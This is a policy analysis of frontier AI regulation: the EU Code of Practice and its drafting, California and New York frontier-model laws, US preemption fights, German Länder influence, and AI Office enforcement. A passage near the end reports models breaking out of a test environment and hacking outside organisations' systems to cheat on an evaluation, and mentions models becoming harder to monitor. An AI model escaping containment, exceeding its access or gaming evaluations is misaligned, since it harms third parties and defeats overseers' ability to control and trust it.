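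The public consultation closed on 9 November, and the Commission plans to adopt the regulation before the end of the year. Last time, it took 102 days after the consultation closed to do so. At that pace, it would adopt this regulation in February 2027. National officials can still propose changes to the draft until the committee votes.

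## The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The implementing acts set out how the Commission may examine a frontier model and fine its developer. The Code of Practice contains most of the detail on what a developer should do to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks. Independent experts wrote the Code between autumn 2024 and July 2025, and neither the Council nor Parliament voted on it.

### How a voluntary code fills in binding duties

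The Code is an optional way to show compliance with the Act's duties. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models, and its safety and security chapter is for the few whose models pose systemic risk. The OECD's *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice* (2026) classes the Code as co-regulation.

Under the safety chapter, a signatory writes a framework describing how it manages risk. Before it releases a model, it identifies the systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It then sends a report on the model to the AI Office. The Code sets out this procedure precisely, but it initially leaves the hardest question, how much risk is acceptable, to the signatory, which proposes and justifies its own criteria.

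According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), enforcement against signatories will focus on whether they follow the Code. Developers that do not sign must report their own measures and explain how they satisfy the Act, for example by comparing them with the Code's. The Code therefore serves as a benchmark for non-signatories too. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

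Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). A company can also leave out a chapter or withdraw at any time.

### Thirteen drafters and a thousand participants

The AI Office chose thirteen chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests in the outcome. They led four working groups on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), more than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, including developers, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups.

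The drafters started from 427 responses to a public consultation. They published a first draft in November 2024, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in December and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) in March. Participants sent 354 written responses to the first draft and 336 to the second. The chairs also held workshops for model developers and met members of the European Parliament and governments' representatives on the AI Board.

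The pace favoured participants with more staff. Comments on the second draft, for instance, were due by 15 January. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage thought the feedback process was working reasonably well but that the chairs faced an "insane schedule".

The Act required a finished code by 2 May 2025, but the final text appeared ten weeks late, 23 days before the duties on general-purpose models began. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reports that companies were meanwhile pressing the Commission to delay enforcement of the Act, and that it refused.

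### Three safety measures from draft to draft

The chairs explained most changes in notes beside the text, which show the objections they were answering but usually not who had raised them. Two unsigned industry papers in the German parliament's lobby register help show who did. The table follows three measures for models with systemic risk. "CBRN" refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

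| Text | External evaluation before release | Risks that every signatory must assess | Reports of serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | "Sufficient independent expert testing", such as by the AI Office and third parties | Included loss of control | Mentioned near misses |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Only if the developer cannot show that the model adds no risk to those already on the market, or lacks the expertise | Cyber offence, CBRN, large-scale harmful manipulation, large-scale illegal discrimination, loss of human oversight | "Without undue delay"; near misses encouraged |
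| Third draft, March 2025 | From November 2025, for every identified risk, unless the model is as safe as one already on the market | Cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation, loss of control | Within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days; known near misses included |
| Final text, July 2025 | Required, unless the model is similarly safe or a search for evaluators fails | The same four | The same four limits; near misses only as data connected with an incident |

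**External evaluation.** The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* is the source for the first draft's wording on external testing. Developers replied that there were few qualified evaluators and that the measure could become a system of official approval before release. Other participants wanted testing to be mandatory. In the second draft, the chairs limited the measure to certain cases and made clear that developers could disagree with the evaluators.

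The chairs tightened the test again in the third draft. A developer could skip outside evaluation only if its model scored no higher than a comparable one on relevant benchmarks, had no additional capabilities and raised no new risk scenarios. A developer that found no evaluator had to count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk was acceptable. In return, the chairs allowed a grace period until November 2025, let developers refuse evaluators who would not protect trade secrets, and made clear that the AI Office need not be the evaluator.

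In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, industry lobbyists asked the chairs to make outside evaluation optional. The European technology policy think tank interface wanted it to be the default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found nobody suitable. The third draft had mentioned a public call of at least two weeks. The final text gives 20 business days, or four weeks, as an example of an adequate search. interface may have persuaded the chairs, although others could have proposed the same period.

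The final exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models requires the developer to have detailed knowledge of the model it uses for comparison, which it normally has only for its own models and some open ones. It therefore cannot easily avoid outside evaluation by comparing its model to a competitor's closed model. A company releasing a model clearly more capable than its last one has to look for an evaluator.

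Signatories must assess every risk on the Code's list of systemic risks, but they decide for themselves whether other risks are systemic. The third draft removed large-scale discrimination from the list. The chairs explained that other parts of the AI Act and other laws, such as the EU's data protection rules, dealt better with some of the risks they had considered.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group that took part in three working groups, called the optional treatment of fundamental rights "unacceptable". Companies objected that the list covered too much. The industry paper on the third draft proposed removing harmful manipulation, arguing that manipulation depends on how a company builds a model into a product. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models, wrote in March 2025 that loss of control was "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a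 plausible hazard. It feared that smaller developers would have no agreed scientific method for showing that they had assessed this risk.

The final text kept the four risks, but the chairs partly answered the complaint about rights. Signatories must draw on examples such as discrimination, privacy and threats to democratic processes when they compile their own list of possible risks. The chairs also expanded the sources of risk that signatories consider to include capabilities that could cause persistent and serious infringements of fundamental rights.

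Participants broadly agreed that developers should report serious incidents and asked for clearer deadlines. The chairs based these on Article 73 of the Act, which sets deadlines for high-risk AI systems. The final Code gives developers two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each time limit starts when the developer learns that its model was involved.

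The final text gives developers five more days to report a serious injury than the third draft, which applied the ten-day limit to all grave physical harm. But it requires them to keep records for five years, up from 12 months in the second draft and 36 months in the third.

### What the last round changed

The next table sets some of the requests on the third draft beside the final text.

| Request | Who made it | Final text |
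|---|---|---|
| Make external evaluation optional | Industry paper | Still required by default |
| Exempt developers only after a failed four-week search | interface | A failed search is one exemption; having a similarly safe model is another |
| Take harmful manipulation off the list | Industry paper | Still listed |
| Move loss of control to the optional risks | Hugging Face | Still listed |
| Restore firm commitments on fundamental rights | CAIDP | Developers must consider these risks, but none is on the list |
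| Drop near misses | Industry paper | Only as data connected with an incident |
| Drop a separate assessment due four weeks after a developer notifies the AI Office of a model | Industry paper | Dropped, but the developer must confirm its framework within the same four weeks |

The industry paper's requests to delete a main commitment failed, but its requests to cut paperwork were more successful. Similarly, after the consultation on the procedural regulation a year later, the Commission adjusted deadlines but kept its powers. The number of commitments in the safety chapter, which covers developers of models with systemic risk, also fell from 19 in the second draft to 16 in the third and 10 in the final text, although the drafters merged many of them.

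### Too close to the companies, or too far beyond the Act?

Critics complained that companies had privileged access to the drafters. Developers had their own workshops with the chairs, but the second draft's description of the process mentions none for civil society. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* announced only in March 2025, with one round left, that the chairs planned to invite civil society organisations to extra sessions as well.

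The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, in *Feedback on version 3, GPAI Code of Practice*, described a related concern that the process was a "Trojan Horse" through which people with little experience of regulation, many of them current or former company employees, were bypassing the EU's legitimate procedures. She at first judged the third draft mostly acceptable, but later added that parts of it did bring misreadings into the Act. She also wanted much more external auditing.

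The best reply to the charge of capture is that only the developers know how they test their models, so the chairs could not have written workable rules without talking to them. The AI Office also barred people with financial interests from serving as chairs, though not people who had once worked in industry. The changes to the external evaluation measure do not look like capture either, because the chairs loosened it in December and tightened it in March.

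The critics' case is stronger on public transparency. The second draft would have had signatories publish their frameworks and model reports, with some redactions, while the final text commits them to publishing only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The chairs said they made the change to fit the Act more closely, which was also the argument the companies usually made.

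Industry lobbyists complained that the drafts went beyond the Act. In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, they objected to reports every six months and to giving outside researchers "non-restrictive" access to released models. Their paper on the third draft cited the Act's Recital 114, which mentions internal or external testing. On that reading, the drafters could not require external testing.

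The chairs read the same recital as support for external testing where appropriate. They could also argue that the Code cannot impose a duty that the Act lacks, because signing it is voluntary. That argument is weaker because the Commission expects companies that do not sign to explain how their measures compare with the Code's. A company that tests only internally can still argue that it complies, but it has to make that case to the AI Office. Only a court could decide whether the Act allows a voluntary text to have this much influence.

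Participants on both sides were unhappy with a compromise they had helped to draft, as Boerner's model predicts for groups with sharply opposed aims. But the case is a poor test of the model, because the chairs could hear participants and then write whatever they chose, which the model rules out, and because there is no similar code drafted without these groups to compare it with.

### Who signed, who refused and who signed in part

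On 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began, the Commission confirmed the Code as a way to show compliance (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). Bertuzzi expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. The United States government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 companies among the first signatories. An earlier version of the Commission's list has 28 names, and a later one has 21. The later list omits eight small organisations and adds one, but gives no reason for the changes. The total matters less than whether the main frontier developers signed, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral are on both lists.

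xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Large Chinese developers such as Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by January 2026 either, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

Most leading American developers therefore signed a text containing commitments that the industry paper had tried to remove. They may have found these commitments tolerable, since several already worked with outside evaluators, or wanted the lighter supervision, or both, but their motives cannot be determined from their signatures alone.

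### Expertise, votes and national governments

A participant who wanted to change the Code had to persuade a few drafters, whereas a government that wants to change a law in the Council needs allies with enough votes. Marietje Schaake, Markus Anderljung and Anka Reuel led the working group responsible for both external evaluation and incident reporting. Six other chairs and vice-chairs shared responsibility for the rest of the safety chapter, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and two people who had helped to set up or build Britain's AI Safety Institute, as a speaker notes in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

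Such drafters could use a definition of a qualified evaluator, a realistic search period or a precedent in the Act. A small organisation that understood model testing could provide these as well as a large government could. Developers could too, and their warning about the shortage of evaluators led to several of the exemptions. It also matters who picks the drafters, much as Crombez and colleagues argue about the choice of the Commission. The AI Office picked the drafters before the first draft existed.

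National governments had no vote on individual clauses. They could argue with the chairs, attend workshops for the AI Board and, through the Board, help judge whether the finished Code was adequate. In their notes on the three measures above, the chairs do not attribute any change to a government. Governments may have influenced the text in meetings, but the drafts do not show it. Industry evidently thought German officials were worth lobbying, since the two industry papers are in the German register.

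The Board could have found the Code inadequate, but by late July 2025 this was a weak threat. The binding duties would still have begun on 2 August, and developers would have had no recognised way to show compliance. That would have hurt the companies that governments seeking looser rules wanted to help. A government with strong views needed to reach the chairs months earlier, or hope that the Commission would instead put common rules to a committee vote.

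The drafters' influence did not extend beyond the text of the Code. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's nine chairs and vice-chairs wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 developers would face the systemic-risk duties. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years, and asked the Commission to update it or find other ways to limit the duties to the most advanced models. They also wanted 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and a team to follow developments at the frontier. These decisions were up to the Commission, which left the threshold out of its 2026 priorities.

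### The signatories' taskforce

The final text still leaves much to interpretation. A developer must give evaluators "adequate" access and time, use methods that are at least "state of the art", and judge whether a new model is "similarly safe". The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently.

At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the taskforce discussed how information about how people use models and how the models behave in practice could help monitor models after release and assess systemic risks. It also discussed web crawling and how copyright holders can opt out of having their work used, according to *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, a report from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. If signatories and the AI Office agree on what adequate monitoring involves, developers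 will have a more specific standard to meet without any change to the Code's wording.

The AI Office also enforces the Act, so the interpretations it supports in these meetings will probably influence what it later demands from developers. The taskforce is made up of signatories, so xAI has a stronger claim to join discussions of safety than of copyright, and Meta has no claim to join either. Safety organisations, independent evaluators and national governments are not signatories. They can send evidence to the AI Office between meetings, and governments can raise questions on the AI Board, but the companies bound by an interpretation are the ones present when the AI Office discusses it.

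## States and federal governments: the United States and Germany

Most of the large developers that signed the EU's Code are American, and since 1 January 2026 they have also had to comply with a California law on frontier models. An American state can pass such a law on its own authority, and the law stays in force until Congress displaces it (preemption). Germany's sixteen states, the Länder, cannot do this for frontier models because the AI Act already covers the subject for the whole Union. Their governments instead use the Bundesrat, through which they take part in federal lawmaking, to try to influence the position the federal government takes to Brussels.

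American states and German Länder face different deadlines. A state legislator whose bill fails can introduce another the next year, unless Congress has acted by then. A Land has to persuade the German federal government before the Council fixes its position, and has much less influence afterwards.

### California's veto and what followed

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and cost more than $100 million. Developers would have had to follow a written safety protocol, be able to shut a model down completely, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million.

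In August 2024 a state Assembly committee amended the bill in several ways that critics had requested. It dropped a planned state agency for frontier models, replaced criminal penalties for false statements with civil ones, and lowered the standard for developers from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". Anthropic, which had asked for much of this, then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Google, Meta, OpenAI and several Californian Democrats in Congress still opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle the subject.

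The legislature passed the amended bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. This was probably not his main objection, because a year later he signed a law that puts its heaviest duties only on the largest developers. The August concessions had satisfied some critics, but Newsom had promised nothing in return.

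On the day of the veto, he also announced that a group of experts, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, would advise the state. Their final report, published in June 2025, recommended that developers publish their safety practices and report incidents, that outsiders evaluate models, and that the law protect whistleblowers. It also advised lawmakers to combine computing thresholds with other measures.

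Wiener had begun that year with a modest bill, SB 53, on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July he added duties on developers and cited the experts' report. Legislators removed a requirement for outside audits in September, and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. All developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when they release a model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

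California therefore got its law a year later, without the outside audits, the shutdown requirement or the ban on releasing dangerous models. The veto may not fully explain why the law was lighter. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on regulating frontier AI by having developers adopt and publish safety frameworks, and by 2025 several large companies already did so. SB 53 made that practice mandatory, which was easier for them to accept than the vetoed bill.

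### Six months to rewrite New York's law

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, on 12 June 2025. The vote was 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*. Legislative leaders in New York can hold a bill for months before sending it to the governor, and Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign this one until 19 December, so for half a year the companies and the bill's supporters had only her to persuade.

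Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. She and the bill's sponsor, Assembly member Alex Bores, then negotiated a compromise. New York customarily handles such compromises through a chapter amendment, in which the governor signs the original bill in exchange for legislators' promise to pass a second one with the agreed changes.

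The text she signed in December was therefore still the one the legislature had passed in June. It kept the old definition of a covered developer, based on the cost of computing (National Law Review, *New York's RAISE Act*, 2026). Legislators introduced the second bill on 6 January 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no developer had to comply with the June version.

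Comparing the June text with the amended law shows what the late negotiation changed. Many of the changes came from California's law.

| Subject | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the heaviest duties | More than $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million |
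| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Time to report a safety incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Highest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeated violations | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |
| Dedicated supervisory office | None | An office in the state's financial regulator | None |
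| Disclosure of who owns the developer | None | Required | None |

Hochul got most of what she had threatened to impose. The final law cut the fines by 90% and dropped the June bill's strictest provision, a ban on releasing dangerous models. But the sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline, and New York gained an office and a duty to disclose ownership, both of which California lacks. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) also lists incident response and penalties as points on which New York went further. Because legislators had already passed a strict bill, Bores had provisions he could trade in the negotiations.

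The bill had passed with more than the two-thirds of each chamber (42 senators and 100 Assembly members) needed to override a veto. But New York legislators seldom override a governor, and those who vote for a bill in June may not vote in January to defy the head of their own party.

Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. Hochul had other reasons to copy California. The same companies would have to comply with both laws, and President Trump had signed an executive order against state AI regulation eight days before she signed the bill. The public record does not show how much each of these factors influenced her. Whatever her reasons, California's already enacted law gave her a respectable way to weaken New York's stricter bill.

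### Congress and preemption, 2025 and 2026

All this time, opponents of state laws were also trying to remove them through Congress. The table follows their attempts.

| Date | Attempt | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | The House of Representatives passes a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws as part of a budget bill | The Senate removes it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Republican leaders in the House look for a way to add preemption to the annual defence bill | Congress passes the defence bill without it |
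| 11 December 2025 | President Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws | The laws stay in force unless a court strikes them down |
| June 2026 | A draft Great American AI Act would preempt state laws on AI model development for three years | Its sponsors introduce only the part on frontier models, in July |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act would set uniform national standards | No vote of the full House by mid-September |
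| December 2026 | Three bills on frontier AI are pending | None would preempt stronger state laws |

The 99 to 1 vote overstates the opposition to preemption. Senators had tried to save the moratorium by tying it to federal broadband money and then by shortening it to five years. When Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, abandoned that compromise, the moratorium was certain to lose, and even Ted Cruz, its main advocate, voted to remove it. Senators could also delete it without endangering the budget bill. The moratorium would have been harder to stop if rejecting it had meant rejecting the whole bill.

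A president cannot displace state law by executive order, so Trump's order left state AI rules unchanged. It did make regulation riskier for states. He directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list burdensome ones and withhold some broadband funds from states that have them. He also asked his advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports that the defence bill passed that month did include provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies use AI.

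In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, whose ability to exploit software vulnerabilities also drew the European Parliament's attention. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, sees a remarkable shift afterward among officials who had dismissed such risks and worked mostly on displacing state laws. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, its preemption clause targeted state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. California and New York have such laws.

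Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption clause made it worse than nothing. Groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed the draft (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026). Obernolte and Trahan introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, seven weeks after the draft. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes this as fast for Congress on any subject. The sponsors' summary promised national standards for transparency, audits and incident reporting to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

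The bargaining model helps to explain why preemption kept failing. If Congress does nothing, state laws remain, so anyone content with them can wait. Companies, by contrast, need a federal law, and they need it more with every state that adds its own rules. But the pressure on them is limited, because California's and New York's laws mostly require them to publish documents and report incidents, which they can tolerate for a long time.

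### The bills of December 2026 and the new majority

By early December three bills on frontier AI were pending. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published by the newsletter Transformer, compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ over who tests the models and how much a developer must prove before release.

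| Bill | Sponsors | Who evaluates models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Representative Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | The least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet federal safety standards before internal or external use |

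The SAFE AI Act, which goes furthest, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to keep within limits on how fast capabilities grow and to maintain meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research. Their main objection is that most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once.

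Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's original sponsor, is still talking to Trahan but has not signed the revised text. That leaves the SAFE AI Act, which Maloy supports, as the only one of the three bills with a Republican backer.

The November 2026 midterm elections explain part of the change. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. The majority chooses committee chairs and decides which bills reach a vote, and AI bills have mostly stalled waiting for a vote. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Sponsors who expect their party to control the floor have less reason to offer preemption in advance to win Republican support.

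The bills' sponsors may still have to offer preemption later. Ending debate on most Senate bills takes 60 of 100 votes, and President Trump can veto whatever passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Republicans who dislike state laws could therefore ask for preemption in exchange for supporting a federal law. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts also lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them and can change them first. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft that its sponsors have not yet introduced.

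The executive branch has meanwhile moved towards oversight on its own. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. They also report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A later president could drop such a demand more easily than Congress could repeal a law.

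### What the Länder can ask for under Article 23

Article 23 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, requires the federal government to inform the Bundesrat of EU matters fully and as early as possible. A statute on cooperation in EU affairs also requires the government to give the Bundesrat time to submit an opinion before the government settles its negotiating position. How much weight the opinion carries depends on the subject.

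- If the federal parliament has the power to legislate but the proposal affects the interests of the Länder, the federal government must take the opinion into account. It can still decide otherwise.
- If the proposal mainly affects the Länder's own legislative powers, their authorities or their administrative procedures, the federal government must give the opinion decisive weight. In a dispute the Bundesrat can insist by a two-thirds majority, within limits that protect the federal government's responsibility for the country as a whole.
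- If the proposal mainly affects the Länder's exclusive powers over schools, culture or broadcasting, a representative chosen by the Bundesrat negotiates for Germany in the Council.

AI affects all of these, since the Länder run the schools, most of the police and much of market surveillance. However, the Bundesrat (2021) did not claim decisive weight for its opinion on the AI Act. It adopted the opinion on 17 September 2021, almost five months after the Commission's proposal and more than fourteen months before the Council fixed its position.

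In its 84-point opinion, the Bundesrat asked the federal government to seek a narrower definition of AI, warning that the draft could cover the calculation of an average or a linear regression. It wanted the phrase "statistical approaches" deleted. It also wanted the EU to keep out of policing, or at least to put police use of AI in a separate law. It asked for consideration of extending the ban on social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour, to some companies. None of the points concerns general-purpose models, which the Commission had left out of its draft and which the Council began to discuss two months later.

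The federal government at least partly followed the Bundesrat on policing. During the Council negotiations in 2022, Germany called for separate rules on public authorities' use of AI, according to AlgorithmWatch's *How the German government decided not to protect people*. The campaign group considers this a retreat from protecting fundamental rights, because Germany also asked for looser requirements in policing, migration and border control. The Council kept policing in the Act, with exceptions, and excluded national security, defence and military purposes, according to eucrim's *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*. When ministers adopted the text, German digital minister Volker Wissing still saw "room for improvement" on law enforcement and biometrics, IAPP reports.

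The Council also dropped statistical approaches from the definition and extended the ban on social scoring to private companies. The Bundesrat had wanted the first change and suggested a version of the second, but so had others. In December 2021, the Commission had told the Bundesrat that it would take account of the concern about statistical methods (Europäische Kommission's *Stellungnahme der Europäischen Kommission zu dem Beschluss des Bundesrates* (2021)).

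The Bundesrat voted on its opinion nine days before a federal election. Olaf Scholz's coalition, which took office in December with its own policy on facial recognition, handled most of Germany's negotiations on the Council position. Federal police and interior officials also had their own reasons to want looser rules. The opinion and the German position partly agree, but that is weak evidence that the opinion influenced the government.

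### Fifteen months early, then two weeks late

On 12 December 2022, the digital ministers of the Länder took up general-purpose models in *Positionierung der Länder gegenüber der geplanten KI-Verordnung der Europäischen Union* (Digitalministertreffen D16, 2022). They asked for a law that would strengthen European open-source models, and for approval and safety mechanisms with a separate risk classification for each model. They also urged the federal government to negotiate more actively in the Council, which had adopted its position six days earlier. Trilogue was still to come, and the Council reopened its mandate on models a year later, but the ministers had missed the stage at which a German expert could have proposed their wording in the working party.

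The problem was clearer with the Digital Omnibus. The Bundesrat (2026) adopted its opinion on the amendment on 27 March 2026, just over four months after the proposal and slightly faster than in 2021. But the Council had fixed its mandate two weeks earlier, on 13 March. The Länder supported the Commission's idea of tying the high-risk deadlines to the availability of standards, but the federal government had argued against it in February and the Council had already abandoned it. The Commission replied to the opinion on 17 June, the day after Parliament adopted the final text (Europäische Kommission's *Stellungnahme der Europäischen Kommission zu dem Beschluss des Bundesrates* (2026)).

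The Länder can act faster than this. The Bundesrat (2025) passed a general resolution on the EU's AI rules on 19 December, one month after the proposal and well before the mandate. The federal government's reply (Bundesregierung, 2026), dated 21 April 2026, addresses the resolution point by point and reports agreement on most points. The resolution cannot have influenced the government on one point, because the government says it had already proposed in October 2025, two months earlier, to delete the separate assessment of effects on fundamental rights. The final deal clarified the duty to carry out this assessment but did not delete it.

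In October 2025 the Bundesrat asked that federal or EU authorities, rather than the Länder, supervise AI inside products such as medical devices. The federal government refused outright in another reply, dated 23 March 2026, saying that companies wanted to keep dealing with the authorities they already knew (Bundesregierung, 2026). It also wrote that it was still examining the Commission's plan to move supervision of some AI systems to the AI Office. The Council had settled its mandate ten days earlier.

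### What carries over to Brussels

No one in the EU has a governor's veto. The nearest equivalents are the Commission's exceptional power to withdraw a proposal and a blocking minority of at least four member states. Governor Hochul could replace much of a bill six months after the New York legislature passed it, because nothing became law without her signature or a rarely used override. A German ministry tried to reopen the AI Act in January 2024, after the political deal, but won no changes to the text. Companies and safety organisations that have learned in Albany or Sacramento to save their effort for the governor's signature would be at a disadvantage in the EU, where a late campaign has to win over several governments or a large group in Parliament.

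Member states also cannot do what New York did after California, because once the EU has harmonised a field, they generally may not add stricter rules. The AI Act lets them do so for a few subjects, such as worker protection and police use of remote facial recognition, but not for the duties on general-purpose models, which the Commission alone enforces. The treaties contain a narrow exception, subject to the Commission's approval, for a state with new scientific evidence of a problem specific to it, but the risks of frontier models are hardly specific to one country. The Act is thus both a minimum and a maximum for national governments, while the three American bills would set only a minimum.

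Missing a chance to influence the rules therefore matters more in the EU. Wiener returned with a new bill after one year and needed nobody's permission. A European government unhappy with the model duties has to wait until the Commission proposes an amendment or revises the rules by delegated act. American states can also test different rules side by side, so legislators elsewhere can see whether a 72-hour deadline works better than a 15-day one. The EU gives up this comparison in order to have one set of rules.

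Some of the American experience applies to the EU. Newsom's veto shows the risk of making concessions to people who cannot secure final approval. A rapporteur who weakens a clause to please one government runs the same risk if that government cannot bring a qualified majority with it. Hochul's use of SB 53 shows the value of a text that is already law elsewhere, which fits the theory that governments gain when their own rule becomes the template. In the EU, though, a national government can supply such a text on duties for AI models only before common rules exist.

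A Land or any other region should plan its work around the Council's calendar rather than its own. The Bundesrat took four or five months to produce an opinion in both 2021 and 2026, but the opinion came early in the Council's process the first time and too late the second.

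## Openings for AI safety advocates from 2027

Both the Council's calendar and the AI Office's enforcement now matter to anyone trying to influence frontier model duties. The Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, and its cases will show developers what words such as "adequate" and "state of the art" require in practice.

### What the AI Office has asked since August

Earlier in 2026, the Commission still depended on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. IAPP reported that OpenAI offered it access to a new model, while Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency about Mythos, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson said that once the AI Office had its new powers, it would get access to Mythos if needed.

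Days before those powers began, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face's systems to cheat on an evaluation (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked three other organisations during testing. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's rapporteurs on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

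The AI Office's letters of 24 August, titled "Simple request for information", went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that most had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. The AI Office asked only some developers of the most advanced models about safety. Its questions covered how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

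A company that ignores a request can expect a second one and then a fine. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received information requests. The AI Office had found that the documents they volunteered about the summer's incidents were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. In November, Uuk reports, the Commission followed up by asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

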